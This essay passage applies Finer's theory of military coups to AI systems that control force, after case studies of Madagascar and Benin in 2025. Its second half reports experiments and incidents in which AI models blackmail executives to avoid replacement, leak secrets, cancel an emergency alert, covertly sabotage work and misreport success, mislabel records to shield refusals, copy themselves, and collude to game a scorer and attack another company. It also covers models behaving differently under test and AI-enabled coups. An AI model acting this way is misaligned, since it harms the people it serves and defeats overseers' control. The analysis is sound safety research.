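Libya provides a clearer example of opportunity. Muammar Qaddafi kept his regular army weak by moving and dismissing its commanders without warning and forbidding live-fire exercises. He relied on a separate guard, which defeated an attempted army coup in May 1984. Edward Luttwak had found no such case by the late 1970s, but the Libyan case shows that rulers' counterweights can sometimes work even after a coup has begun. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that dividing an army this way also makes it less effective in war, as Libya's was against Chad.

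### Coups as a problem of coordination

If officers try to join the winning side, as Gordon Tullock argued, they may share a motive and a good opportunity and still fail to act. Suppose that ten battalion commanders all want the president gone and that any five of them could remove him. All ten will move and he will fall if each expects the others to move, but nobody will move if each expects the others to stay in barracks. The officers' motives and the president's defences are the same in both cases. Only the officers' expectations of one another differ, and Finer's two conditions do not cover these.

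Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on interviews about coup attempts in Ghana and on a worldwide list of attempts since 1950. Singh argues that most officers want to end up on the winning side and to avoid a bloody fight within the army. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone else that they have already won, which is why they try to seize the radio or television station early, even though it has little military value. He rejects the view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, in which soldiers support the side they prefer.

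In this account, rank affects how easily plotters can shape expectations. Generals can call a meeting and present the takeover as settled. Colonels have troops and can make a broadcast. Sergeants have little authority over other units and often have to seize people and buildings by surprise. Singh found that attempts led from the top of the military succeed most often and those led from the bottom least often.

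He mainly explains why coup attempts succeed or fail, and has much less to say about why soldiers begin them. His work improves on Finer's account of opportunity, because a government's weakness helps plotters only if other officers notice it and expect one another to act on it.

Failed coups can also affect officers' expectations. According to the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, a government that survives an attempt shows every officer that it is fairly strong. Officers may then stay loyal however much they dislike it, because each expects the others to stay loyal too. Belkin and Schofer treat a recent coup as a sign of danger, but count only successful coups. The two arguments are compatible if officers conclude from a successful coup that governments can be overthrown and conclude the opposite from a failed one.

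### Separating benefits, strength and information

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo 2026) turns this coordination problem into a statistical model. It separately estimates the benefits a successful coup would bring to those who join it, the strength of the regime, and the quality of potential participants' information about that strength. The benefits roughly correspond to Finer's motive, and the regime's strength to his opportunity.

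In their model, a coup attempt begins whenever the benefits are positive. Each potential participant, officer or civilian, then decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join equals or exceeds a number representing the regime's strength. A regime with a strength of 0.5 falls if at least half of them join. A regime with a strength below 0 falls whatever they do, and one above 1 cannot be overthrown.

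If everyone knew the regime's strength exactly, a regime of strength 0.5 could either fall or survive, as in the example of the president with ten commanders. Economists get a single prediction by using a "global game", a model in which each person receives a slightly different private impression of the regime's strength and joins the attempt to overthrow it only if it looks weak enough.

The cut-off follows from the expected-value formula used earlier, where an officer with 10 to gain and 20 to lose was indifferent at a 0.67 chance of success. When impressions are very precise, an officer whose impression leaves him exactly undecided cannot tell whether he is more or less optimistic than his colleagues, so he considers any share of them equally likely to join. If the coup needs a share *s*, he puts its chance of success at 1 − *s*, which is at least 0.67 only if *s* is 0.33 or less.

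A regime that a third of the officers could bring down therefore falls, and one that needs half of them survives, although all the officers would gain by acting together. More generally, a regime survives if the share of officers needed to bring it down is above *b* ÷ (*b* + *k*), where *b* is the benefit of success and *k* the cost of failure. A stronger motive raises this cut-off, so it makes success more likely as well as making officers more willing to try. This may partly explain why Thompson found that coups over corporate grievances succeeded more often.

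Baker and colleagues apply the model to the Cline Center's coup registry for about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 had a coup attempt, and 376 of those had a successful one. The estimated benefits of a coup were lower in countries that were richer, more democratic or faster growing, and in those with older regimes. Protest raised the estimated benefits. The estimates of regime strength are less precise because only years with coup attempts provide evidence about it.

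To show how each part of the model affects its results, the researchers changed one feature at a time by a standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between cases, and recalculated the results for the 5,076 country-years with enough data.

| Feature increased | Country-years with a coup or attempt | Country-years with a successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual record) | 398 | 173 |
| Democracy | 370 | 163 |
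| Coup-proofing | 398 | 200 |
| Reliability of information | 398 | 173 |

The figure of 398 is the same in the last two rows because the model assumes that attempts depend only on benefits, so a stronger regime or better information cannot deter any attempts. This assumption is hard to accept, because Finer thought most soldiers weigh their chances before they act, and Powell found that counterbalancing reduces attempts. It also makes any feature associated with frequent attempts look like a benefit. Poverty, for example, may lead to attempts by weakening a government's defences, but it would appear in the results as a motive.

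Studies differ on why democracy would make coups less likely. Belkin and Schofer treat open political competition as a sign of legitimacy, which makes a coup harder to carry out, while Baker and colleagues treat democracy as making a coup less rewarding. Both studies find fewer coups under democracy, but their findings don't show which explanation is right.

Regimes that do more coup-proofing appear weaker, and Baker and colleagues suggest this is because governments in danger are the ones that take precautions. Belkin and Schofer's data support this explanation: in 124 countries between 1966 and 1986, governments with higher coup risk did more counterbalancing. This tendency should make counterbalancing look less effective than it is, so Powell's finding that it deterred coup attempts is more persuasive.

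Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing does not change the benefits of a coup. Finer's evidence that soldiers hate rival forces such as militias suggests that it can. But when Baker and colleagues dropped the assumption in one version of their model, the estimated effect of coup-proofing on benefits was close to zero and their other results barely changed.

The study's treatment of information is its most original part and has the thinnest evidence. Nobody knows how many people were ready to join each coup, so Baker and colleagues assume that coups recorded as popular had nearly everyone's support and that those recorded as conspiratorial had almost nobody's. Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while none of the 198 conspiratorial ones did. The Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from attempted and realised coups, so if the 198 are those conspiracies, they failed by definition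 and their failure is not evidence about coordination.

In Baker and colleagues' typical estimate, private impressions are unreliable, so someone following the model would give his own impression about a quarter of the weight and rely on the regime's publicly visible characteristics for the rest. More reliable information hardly changed how many coups succeeded. It mainly reduced the number of widely supported coups that failed, from three to about one, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people behaved only partly as global games predict.

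### Madagascar in October 2025

Young people in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, began protesting against water and power cuts on 25 September 2025. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government a few days later, but the protests continued, and the United Nations reported at least 22 deaths. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel, administration and technical services, joined the demonstrators after urging the security forces to refuse orders to shoot. The next day the unit claimed command of the armed forces.

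Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October the National Assembly voted to impeach him, and a CAPSAT officer, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power. Randrianirina was sworn in as president three days later.

Evidence of motive predated the crisis. The authorities had jailed Randrianirina in 2023 on accusations of inciting a mutiny. His unit had also mutinied in 2009, when it helped bring Rajoelina to power, so its officers knew they could decide who governed.

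The opportunity was also visible, at least by early October. The government needed soldiers to control the streets, which fits Finer's category of overt or latent crisis, and the public had turned against the government. Most Malagasy respondents had already said in an Afrobarometer survey that they would accept a military takeover if leaders abused their power.

The unit's refusal to shoot at crowds also made coordination easier. Refusing is less dangerous for a soldier than attacking a palace, and it does not require other units to act immediately. Once the crowds had welcomed CAPSAT, officers elsewhere could see that defending the president would mean fighting both the unit and the public.

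### Benin in December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked the residence of Benin's president, Patrice Talon, and announced on state television that they had removed him. They complained about worsening security in the north, where jihadists had killed dozens of soldiers that year, and about the treatment of the dead soldiers' families.

Loyal troops retook the television station within hours. At Benin's request, Nigeria sent fighter jets and soldiers, and France gave surveillance and logistical support. That evening, Talon said on television that the situation was under control.

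These officers had a grievance much like the one behind the coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, but a poorer opportunity than Randrianirina had. No mass protest had made Talon dependent on the army in his capital. He was due to leave office after an election in April 2026, so people who disliked him had a reason to wait, although the main opposition party could not field a candidate.

The plotters also failed to persuade the rest of the army that they had won. They took the television station, as Singh would expect, but officers who heard the broadcast had good reason to doubt it, because the plotters had not captured the president and his guard was still fighting. Foreign help for the government then made the plotters' position hopeless. They could not easily have predicted that help, because West African governments had threatened to use force after Niger's 2023 coup but had not done so.

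### Whether an observer could have told them apart

At the start of 2025, the statistical models would have shown little difference between Benin and Madagascar. Neither country had experienced a successful coup in the previous ten years, so both would have scored zero on that part of Belkin and Schofer's index. Benin is more than twice as rich per person as Madagascar, but on Baker and colleagues' estimates, doubling a country's income lowers the yearly chance of a coup attempt only from 8 per cent to just over 6.

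By 10 October, the day before CAPSAT joined the protesters, an observer using Finer's model could reasonably have said that Madagascar's army had an opportunity to intervene and that at least some of its officers might want to. The observer would not have expected a coup attempt in Benin in December. If told that one was coming, he could have judged it more likely to fail than the one in Madagascar, because Talon faced no crisis in the streets. He could therefore have used the model to compare the two attempts' chances of success, but not to predict when soldiers would act in Benin.

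The forecast for Madagascar would also have been uncertain, because similar protests elsewhere did not lead to military rule. In Morocco, young people began large demonstrations over health care and education in the same week as the Malagasy, and the army stayed out of politics. In Nepal in September 2025, protesters brought down the prime minister and burned the parliament building, and for a few days the army was the only authority in the capital. The army chief's talks with the protesters led to a civilian interim government under a former chief justice, Sushila Karki.

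Nepal's generals had at least as good an opportunity as Randrianirina. Finer would say that they lacked the disposition, and some evidence from before the crisis supports this. The Nepalese army supported King Gyanendra when he seized direct power in 2005, but it has never taken power for itself. By contrast, Randrianirina's unit, CAPSAT, had already helped to overthrow one president, and he had been imprisoned over an alleged mutiny.

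## Applying the motive condition to AI systems that hold force

An AI system holds force when it directs weapons, troops or other means of coercion, or when their use depends on it. A government that relied on such a system would face a version of the guardianship dilemma. Finer wrote only about people, so applying his conditions to machines is an analogy. The evidence is also indirect, because the AI systems in the best-documented cases handled email, code and company records and did not command weapons.

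Nobody has established that an AI system has a conscious motive or a will to act, the two parts of Finer's disposition. Evaluators use the more modest idea of propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way when it is able to. They can measure this without settling whether the system wants anything, and words such as "object" and "blackmail" need only describe what it writes and does. The analogy with military motive is useful if a system acts against the people in charge when it has a particular reason to, and otherwise obeys. Researchers can check this by changing the reason and keeping the rest of the situation the same, which nobody could do with General Mahmud.

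### Changing the motive while the opportunity stays the same

*Agentic Misalignment* describes a test of this kind that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran in 2025 on 16 language models from several companies. Each model played an email agent at a fictional firm and could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. The messages revealed that a new executive was having an affair, which the model could use to threaten him. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they did close off gentler options, for example by implying that the rest of the board could not be reached.

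They then varied two possible reasons for the model to act. In some versions the executive was about to replace the model with a newer one. In others the model had instructions to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests, and the firm was turning away from that goal. In a second scenario, the model worked for a military contractor and could leak confidential blueprints to a rival that claimed to share its goal. For some of the models, the table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the model misbehaved.

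| Model | Blackmail, with both reasons | Blackmail, with replacement threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |

When the models had neither reason, none blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked a document in one run. The models in these control runs had much the same access and the same secrets, so like Mahmud they had the opportunity without the disposition.

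The models also differed in their motives. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone just to avoid replacement, but it leaked documents to serve its assigned goal in almost every run. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed someone even when the emails said that its successor would have the same priorities. Claude Sonnet 3.7 seldom misbehaved unless it had both reasons, avoiding replacement and serving its goal. The last column records a different kind of misbehavior in a different scenario, so comparing it with the others does not show whether a goal is a stronger motive than survival.

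Another experiment came closer to the use of force. The executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Of the ten models in the results, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. All ten had both reasons for removing him. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived, but wanted to know whether models would rule out killing whatever their reasons, and most did not.

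These rates are weak evidence of how often such misconduct would happen in ordinary use. The researchers kept rewriting the prompts until two Claude models were likely to misbehave, and they left the models a choice between harm and failure. They also put the affair and the replacement close together in a short set of emails, which may have prompted the models to use the affair to try to prevent the replacement. In 2025 the company knew of no real case. The experiments do show that the misconduct depended on the reasons the models were given, since it almost disappeared when the researchers removed them.

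Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that, after changes to safety training, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the original test. This is a large improvement, but only on one scenario, which Anthropic had already published and studied closely. Newer models still engage in misconduct in other scenarios.

### A sense of mission

An AI system shows the counterpart of an officer's sense of mission when it acts on its own view of what its principals need. Its principals are the developers, companies and users whose instructions it should follow.

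In the 2025 experiments, the mission came from the instructions. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, and each led to some leaks. The leak rate ranged from 2 per cent, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 per cent, when the goal was individual autonomy. Finer found something similar among soldiers, whose belief that they were saving the nation accompanied nearly any policy.

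In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which newer models acted on their own objections. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent at an AI company. The agent had objected to an experiment on another model because it believed the experiment would leave that model unable to withdraw its consent. After its manager overruled it, Gemini secretly altered the work so that the experiment had no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the manager asked specific questions.

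Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and none of the other ten models did so in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped or changed the work in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. The objection came partly from the researchers, who had written the agent's earlier complaints into the message history it read, but each model still had to decide what to do after those complaints failed.

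The models that interfered openly acted like Finer's arbitrating armies, which blocked a particular decision but left the government in office. The covert cases fit his definition of intervention less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced its principals' policy with its own, as an intervening army does, but it did so by deceiving them rather than constraining them. In a system that holds force, such deception could be worse than a threat, because a cabinet that is threatened at least knows its orders are in dispute.

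A second experiment by Lynch and colleagues isolates the effect of a model's own moral view. Models judged 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for instance because the work would help a government monitor its citizens. They had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. When told that developers would use the records marked "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86 per cent of calls. When told that developers would use the records marked "compliant" instead, it did so in 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent.

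The records were identical, so the judges were changing their answers to protect conduct they approved of. Models from other companies did this much less, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, so the comparison is not fair.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified one wrong answer by arguing that the refusing model had obeyed "Anthropic's real instructions" and so had complied with its genuine operator. MacArthur similarly distinguished between the country and its government. If a system can decide for itself who its real principal is, it can disobey almost any order and still claim to be loyal.

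### Corporate interest

In a single AI system, the closest equivalent to an army's corporate interest is a tendency to avoid replacement or new restrictions. Several models showed this tendency in the 2025 experiments, which could not establish its cause. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or doubted that the new system really had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. The argument that the company would suffer is closer to a sense of mission than to corporate interest, and soldiers mix the two in the same way when they defend their budget as a matter of national survival.

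Lynch and colleagues found related behaviour in single runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one simulation, the model learned that an upcoming review might restrict its freedom to act, made unauthorised changes to the company's systems and falsified a manager's approval. In another, it was instructed to accept a shutdown gracefully but made hidden copies of its own records. Single runs show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would.

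Armies also have a common interest because soldiers share a fate. Many copies of an AI system might act together in a similar way, and the best evidence so far is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, and it had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Agents that looked for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

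METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents worked on ways to fool the program that would score their tasks. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find clues about how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

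The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others recruited agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, choosing agents with little budget left. Several agents did wreck their own runs, which gave the others useful information. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

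This is some evidence of solidarity, which Finer treats as the source of an army's will to act as one, but weak evidence of a corporate interest. The agents were not defending their independence or trying to stay in operation. They shared a test that many of them could not pass honestly. They also misjudged the situation. They attacked another company to get around a check they expected the scorer to make on how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

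### Ambition, or power as a means

An AI system has no career, so the usual argument for why it would want power differs from the one for an officer. As Chin (2025) summarises the argument in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, and power helps to achieve almost any goal, so a superintelligent system would tend to seek power whatever its ultimate goal.

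Chin names Chile's coup of September 1973 as the historical precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI. The army ended 46 years of democratic rule, and President Salvador Allende could do little to stop it. Chin notes that people carried out the whole coup, but thinks a capable enough AI system might one day organise something similar from a distance. The comparison covers how fast a government can lose control and how hard it is to regain. It doesn't cover why the Chilean officers wanted to act, which Finer would have asked first.

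If the argument about power is correct, Finer's first condition, motive, hardly matters, because every sufficiently capable system would have one and only opportunity would vary. McMahon and Slantchev made the same assumption about generals. The control runs of 2025 count against the assumption for the models of that time, which had leverage over an executive but did not use it when they had no conflict with him. These results do not refute the argument, because it concerns far more capable systems and because blackmail in those runs would have gained the models nothing.

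The Hugging Face agents sought power as a means to pass a test, collecting other people's credentials and gaining control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to govern anything or to keep their access for its own sake. Similarly, a soldier who steals a lorry to get home on leave exceeds his authority but does not attempt a coup. But an AI system that held force and treated every obstacle to a task in this way could do great damage without any wish to rule.

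It is also unclear how far the agents would have gone. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to cover the first and last questions, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

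What researchers call scheming would most resemble a military conspiracy. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define scheming systems in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as ones that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, and worry that such a system could gather access and resources while helping an AI company with its research. The Free Officers did something like this when they rose through the Egyptian army with their plans already made, whereas the Hugging Face agents mostly improvised over a few days.

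### Mood has no clear counterpart

An officer's mood can lead him to act on an old grievance on one day and not another, but it is hard to find anything comparable in an AI system. One of the Hugging Face agents reacted in capital letters when it discovered the message board, but this is poor evidence of an emotional state because models learn from text in which people write that way.

A mood would also explain little about the results of the 2025 experiments. Claude Opus 3 resorted to blackmail in 51 of 100 runs when it had both reasons. If half of a group of officers with the same grievance rebelled, a historian would look for some difference in their experience or temper. But the model and its situation were the same in every run, and language models normally choose their words partly at random. A grievance also had no time to grow, because each model read about its replacement and responded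 within a single session.

Something like a build-up may be possible in systems that work for months and keep records of past disputes, as the fictional research agent did. Whether or not we call that a mood, it would be easier to study than an officer's feelings because researchers could read the records.

### Civil supremacy

AI developers have written rules that call for something like civil supremacy over their models. Lynch and colleagues quote Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. It rules out deceiving or sabotaging the people the model works for, and tells models to prefer "raising concerns or declining to continue" to drastic action where disobedience seems warranted. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

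These rules leave the principal what Feaver called the right to be wrong, but they also let the model refuse. In an office, refusal does little harm because someone else can do the work. But Finer counted an army's refusal as intervention when it constrained the government. If a state could not use its weapons without the system's cooperation, even an open and honest refusal would be a veto over its defence policy. The cavalry officers' resignations at the Curragh nearly became such a veto over Home Rule. Forbidding refusal would also be dangerous, because a system that never refused would serve people who used it to seize power. The rule that suits an office assistant therefore cannot be applied to an armed system without changes.

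The 2025 experiments varied two possible motives for models to act against their operators, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals. These resemble Kori Schake's two tests of the American military, which are whether it accepts the dismissal of its leaders and whether it carries out policies it dislikes. Many models failed both. Explicit orders reduced the misconduct but did not end it. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use anyone's private affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent, and a ban on disclosing confidential information cut leaks from 96 to 75 per cent. This fits Finer's view that civil supremacy restrained only those soldiers who believed in it.

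Offering a legitimate way to decline helps more but does not fully solve the problem. When Lynch and colleagues let the judges decline to label a record, most Claude judges usually did. But Claude Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong answer in 17 per cent of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27 per cent.

An AI system can also accept authority at first and stop accepting it as events unfold. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to overstate a safety result. It refused to help hide the evidence and raised the matter with the company's leaders, who said they were confident in the result. The model replied that it respected their decision. Then the company published the claim, the responsible employee resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared folder. The model tried to email outside auditors, and when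 the system blocked the email, it gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted the message that she posted to researchers elsewhere. It also warned her several times that she might lose her job.

Many people would sympathise with the model, which had a legitimate concern and had tried the proper channels first. But a commander could not rely on a system that accepted a decision and later worked around it, and the same persistence would be alarming in a system that had misread the evidence. Conduct this drastic was rare in the final version of the scenario, where no model sent out confidential material by itself in more than 3 of 20 runs. That count excludes cases where a model coached a person to send the material, because the researchers had no reliable way to score them.

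### Capability, propensity and deployment

People who evaluate AI systems commonly separate capability (what a system can do) from propensity and from the conditions of its deployment, such as its permissions and the people watching it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a similar division, sorting the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts would succeed against the safeguards).

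METR assessed whether the most capable AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it robust. This finding is more likely to be too mild than too harsh, because the companies could remove non-public information from the report or withdraw without any announcement, and METR admits that it avoided some unflattering claims that it considered marginal or hard to defend.

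Finer needed only two conditions because he could take an army's capability for granted. AI systems differ greatly in capability, and each generation is more capable than the last, so an evaluator has to measure capability separately. A system may be harmless only because it is not yet competent, and its propensities will matter more once it is.

Finer's concept of disposition, on the other hand, includes distinctions that a single measure of propensity misses. Suppose two systems both score zero on a test of blackmail. One may have no reason to resist replacement, like an army without grievances, while the other may have a reason but also a rule against acting on it, like the French officers of the 1890s, who despised the republic but obeyed it. The second system is riskier, because a strong enough reason or a clever enough reinterpretation of the rule could lead it to act. Evaluators can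 begin to tell the two apart by gradually strengthening the reason and by weakening the rule, as the experiments with goals, orders and labels did.

### Where the comparison with soldiers breaks down

Officers' motives come from their families, regions and service, and a government can influence them only slowly. Developers produce an AI system's propensities in training, and whoever writes its instructions can add a goal in one sentence. Its motives are therefore far easier to correct, as the later Claude results suggest, but also far easier to create, by accident or on purpose. Developers do not fully control the result of training, and OpenAI unintentionally trained agents that broke into another company.

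Copies of a model also share whatever propensities training has given it. They do not act identically, since the same model behaved differently from run to run, and METR found that the agents on the message board sometimes quarrelled and got in one another's way. But a government could not count on differences of class, region or conscience to divide an armed force made up of copies of one system. In the Algiers revolt of 1961 most conscripts ignored the rebel officers, and such a force would have no separate group of conscripts who might do the same. Shared propensities also make it less reliable to use one copy to check another. Lynch and colleagues warn that a research agent might sabotage work it objects to and that a judge sharing the objection might not report it. In a small test of ten runs, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled a refusal every time after conducting the audit itself.

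The most serious problem with measuring an AI system's disposition in advance is that the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before it responded to the threat of being replaced. It blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is suggestive at best, because what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. Lynch and colleagues mention a more direct experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the rate rose to about 7 per cent.

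An officer may also hide his views from an interviewer, but he has a career record outside the interview. Most of what is known about a new AI system comes from tests, which are usually too short to detect rare behaviour even if the system is not aware of them. A system that misbehaved once in a thousand runs would pass a test of 100 runs about nine times in ten. If a government then deployed 1,000 copies and each met the same situation once, the chance that at least one misbehaved would be about 63 per cent, assuming the copies acted independently. Copies that communicated, as the ones in July 2026 did, would not be independent, and one that misbehaved might recruit the rest.

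## Applying the opportunity condition to AI systems that hold force

An AI system prone to defying its government could do little harm if ministers could switch it off and carry on as before. In Finer's terms, the system has an opportunity when ministers cannot do this. Opportunity depends on how far the armed forces rely on the system, whether the country is in crisis, and whom the public trusts. These circumstances lie outside the system, so observers can examine them without knowing how it would behave. Opportunity should therefore be easier to assess than the propensities that laboratory experiments try to measure.

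### Military uses of AI in late 2026

The American military has more than 300 AI projects under development. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), they include weapons and tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

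On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. His department will test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to prepare for it. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, explains that the president could set up the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines in an internal memo, according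 to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Army has created an autonomy command (Demarest, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, 2026). It also wants to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and missiles, combat vehicles and resupply boats by the 2028 fiscal year.

Commanders remain responsible for the use of force, but the rules give them considerable discretion. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so an officer may approve one strike or the conditions under which a machine fires by itself. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous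 weapons" has no agreed meaning. Human approval also means little if there is no time for it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate.

### Whether the force can fight without the system

A minister who can dismiss a general without losing much need not fear the general's threats. For an AI system, the equivalent question is whether the armed forces could still fight with it switched off. Besides an off switch, this requires crews who have recently practiced doing the work by hand, enough of them to do it at the speed of a real attack, and supplies and information that reach them by a route the system does not control.

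The GAO's findings suggest that the Pentagon could not answer the question for some of its projects. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six had identified risks in using them in operations, and four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a government that does not monitor a system is unlikely to notice how much its troops have come to rely on it.

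The 2021 guidelines encourage real-time monitoring but are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called them "a memo" that the department expects people to follow. The Pentagon division that helps teach them had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

Project Agincourt will test how well autonomous systems perform. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the military expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a sensible way to buy weapons, but a system that does very well will tend to replace other ways of doing the job, which makes the military more dependent on it. To measure that dependence, the military would have to run some of the same exercises with the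 systems switched off. The plan could reduce it by letting commanders in the Pacific and in Europe each choose their own mix of systems, so that a fault in one system need not affect both.

A force may depend on a company as well as on a machine. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, points out that the US military relies on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for services ranging from sailors' internet access to Army command and control. She writes that in 2023 Musk declined to provide Starlink service in Crimea during a planned Ukrainian attack, which left the Ukrainian forces without the communications they needed. Starlink is a communications network, not a decision-making AI, but an army that rents its AI from a supplier could face the same refusal, and the supplier would need no troops to carry it out.

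### How a crisis shortens review

In wartime, officials have less time to check an AI system before it enters service, and the system is harder to withdraw afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a country facing an existential threat may see a poorly vetted military system as the lesser evil. It adds that pandemics, natural disasters and political instability could lead heads of state to deploy AI under emergency powers, with little oversight from parliament or the public.

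The American military is already shortening its reviews. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and lets them give interim approval when tests show a low or manageable danger. If they refuse approval, they must record their reasons and send them to a joint task force. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official announcement.

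Much of this is reasonable. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's old approval processes as historically lengthy, and the memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons. Ten days may be enough to review a single jammer, but it would be far too short for a system that ran a country's whole air defence. Officials who must justify every refusal will also find it easier to approve.

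In McMahon and Slantchev's model of the guardianship dilemma, by contrast, a general who would have to face a grave and obvious threat himself stays loyal. That prospect would probably not restrain an AI system, which might have no stake in its country's survival or might expect to go on running under the victor. A system with a strong tendency to pursue its assigned goal of defending the country might be more likely to override ministers in wartime, if it calculated that they were losing.

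### Trust in the system and in the government

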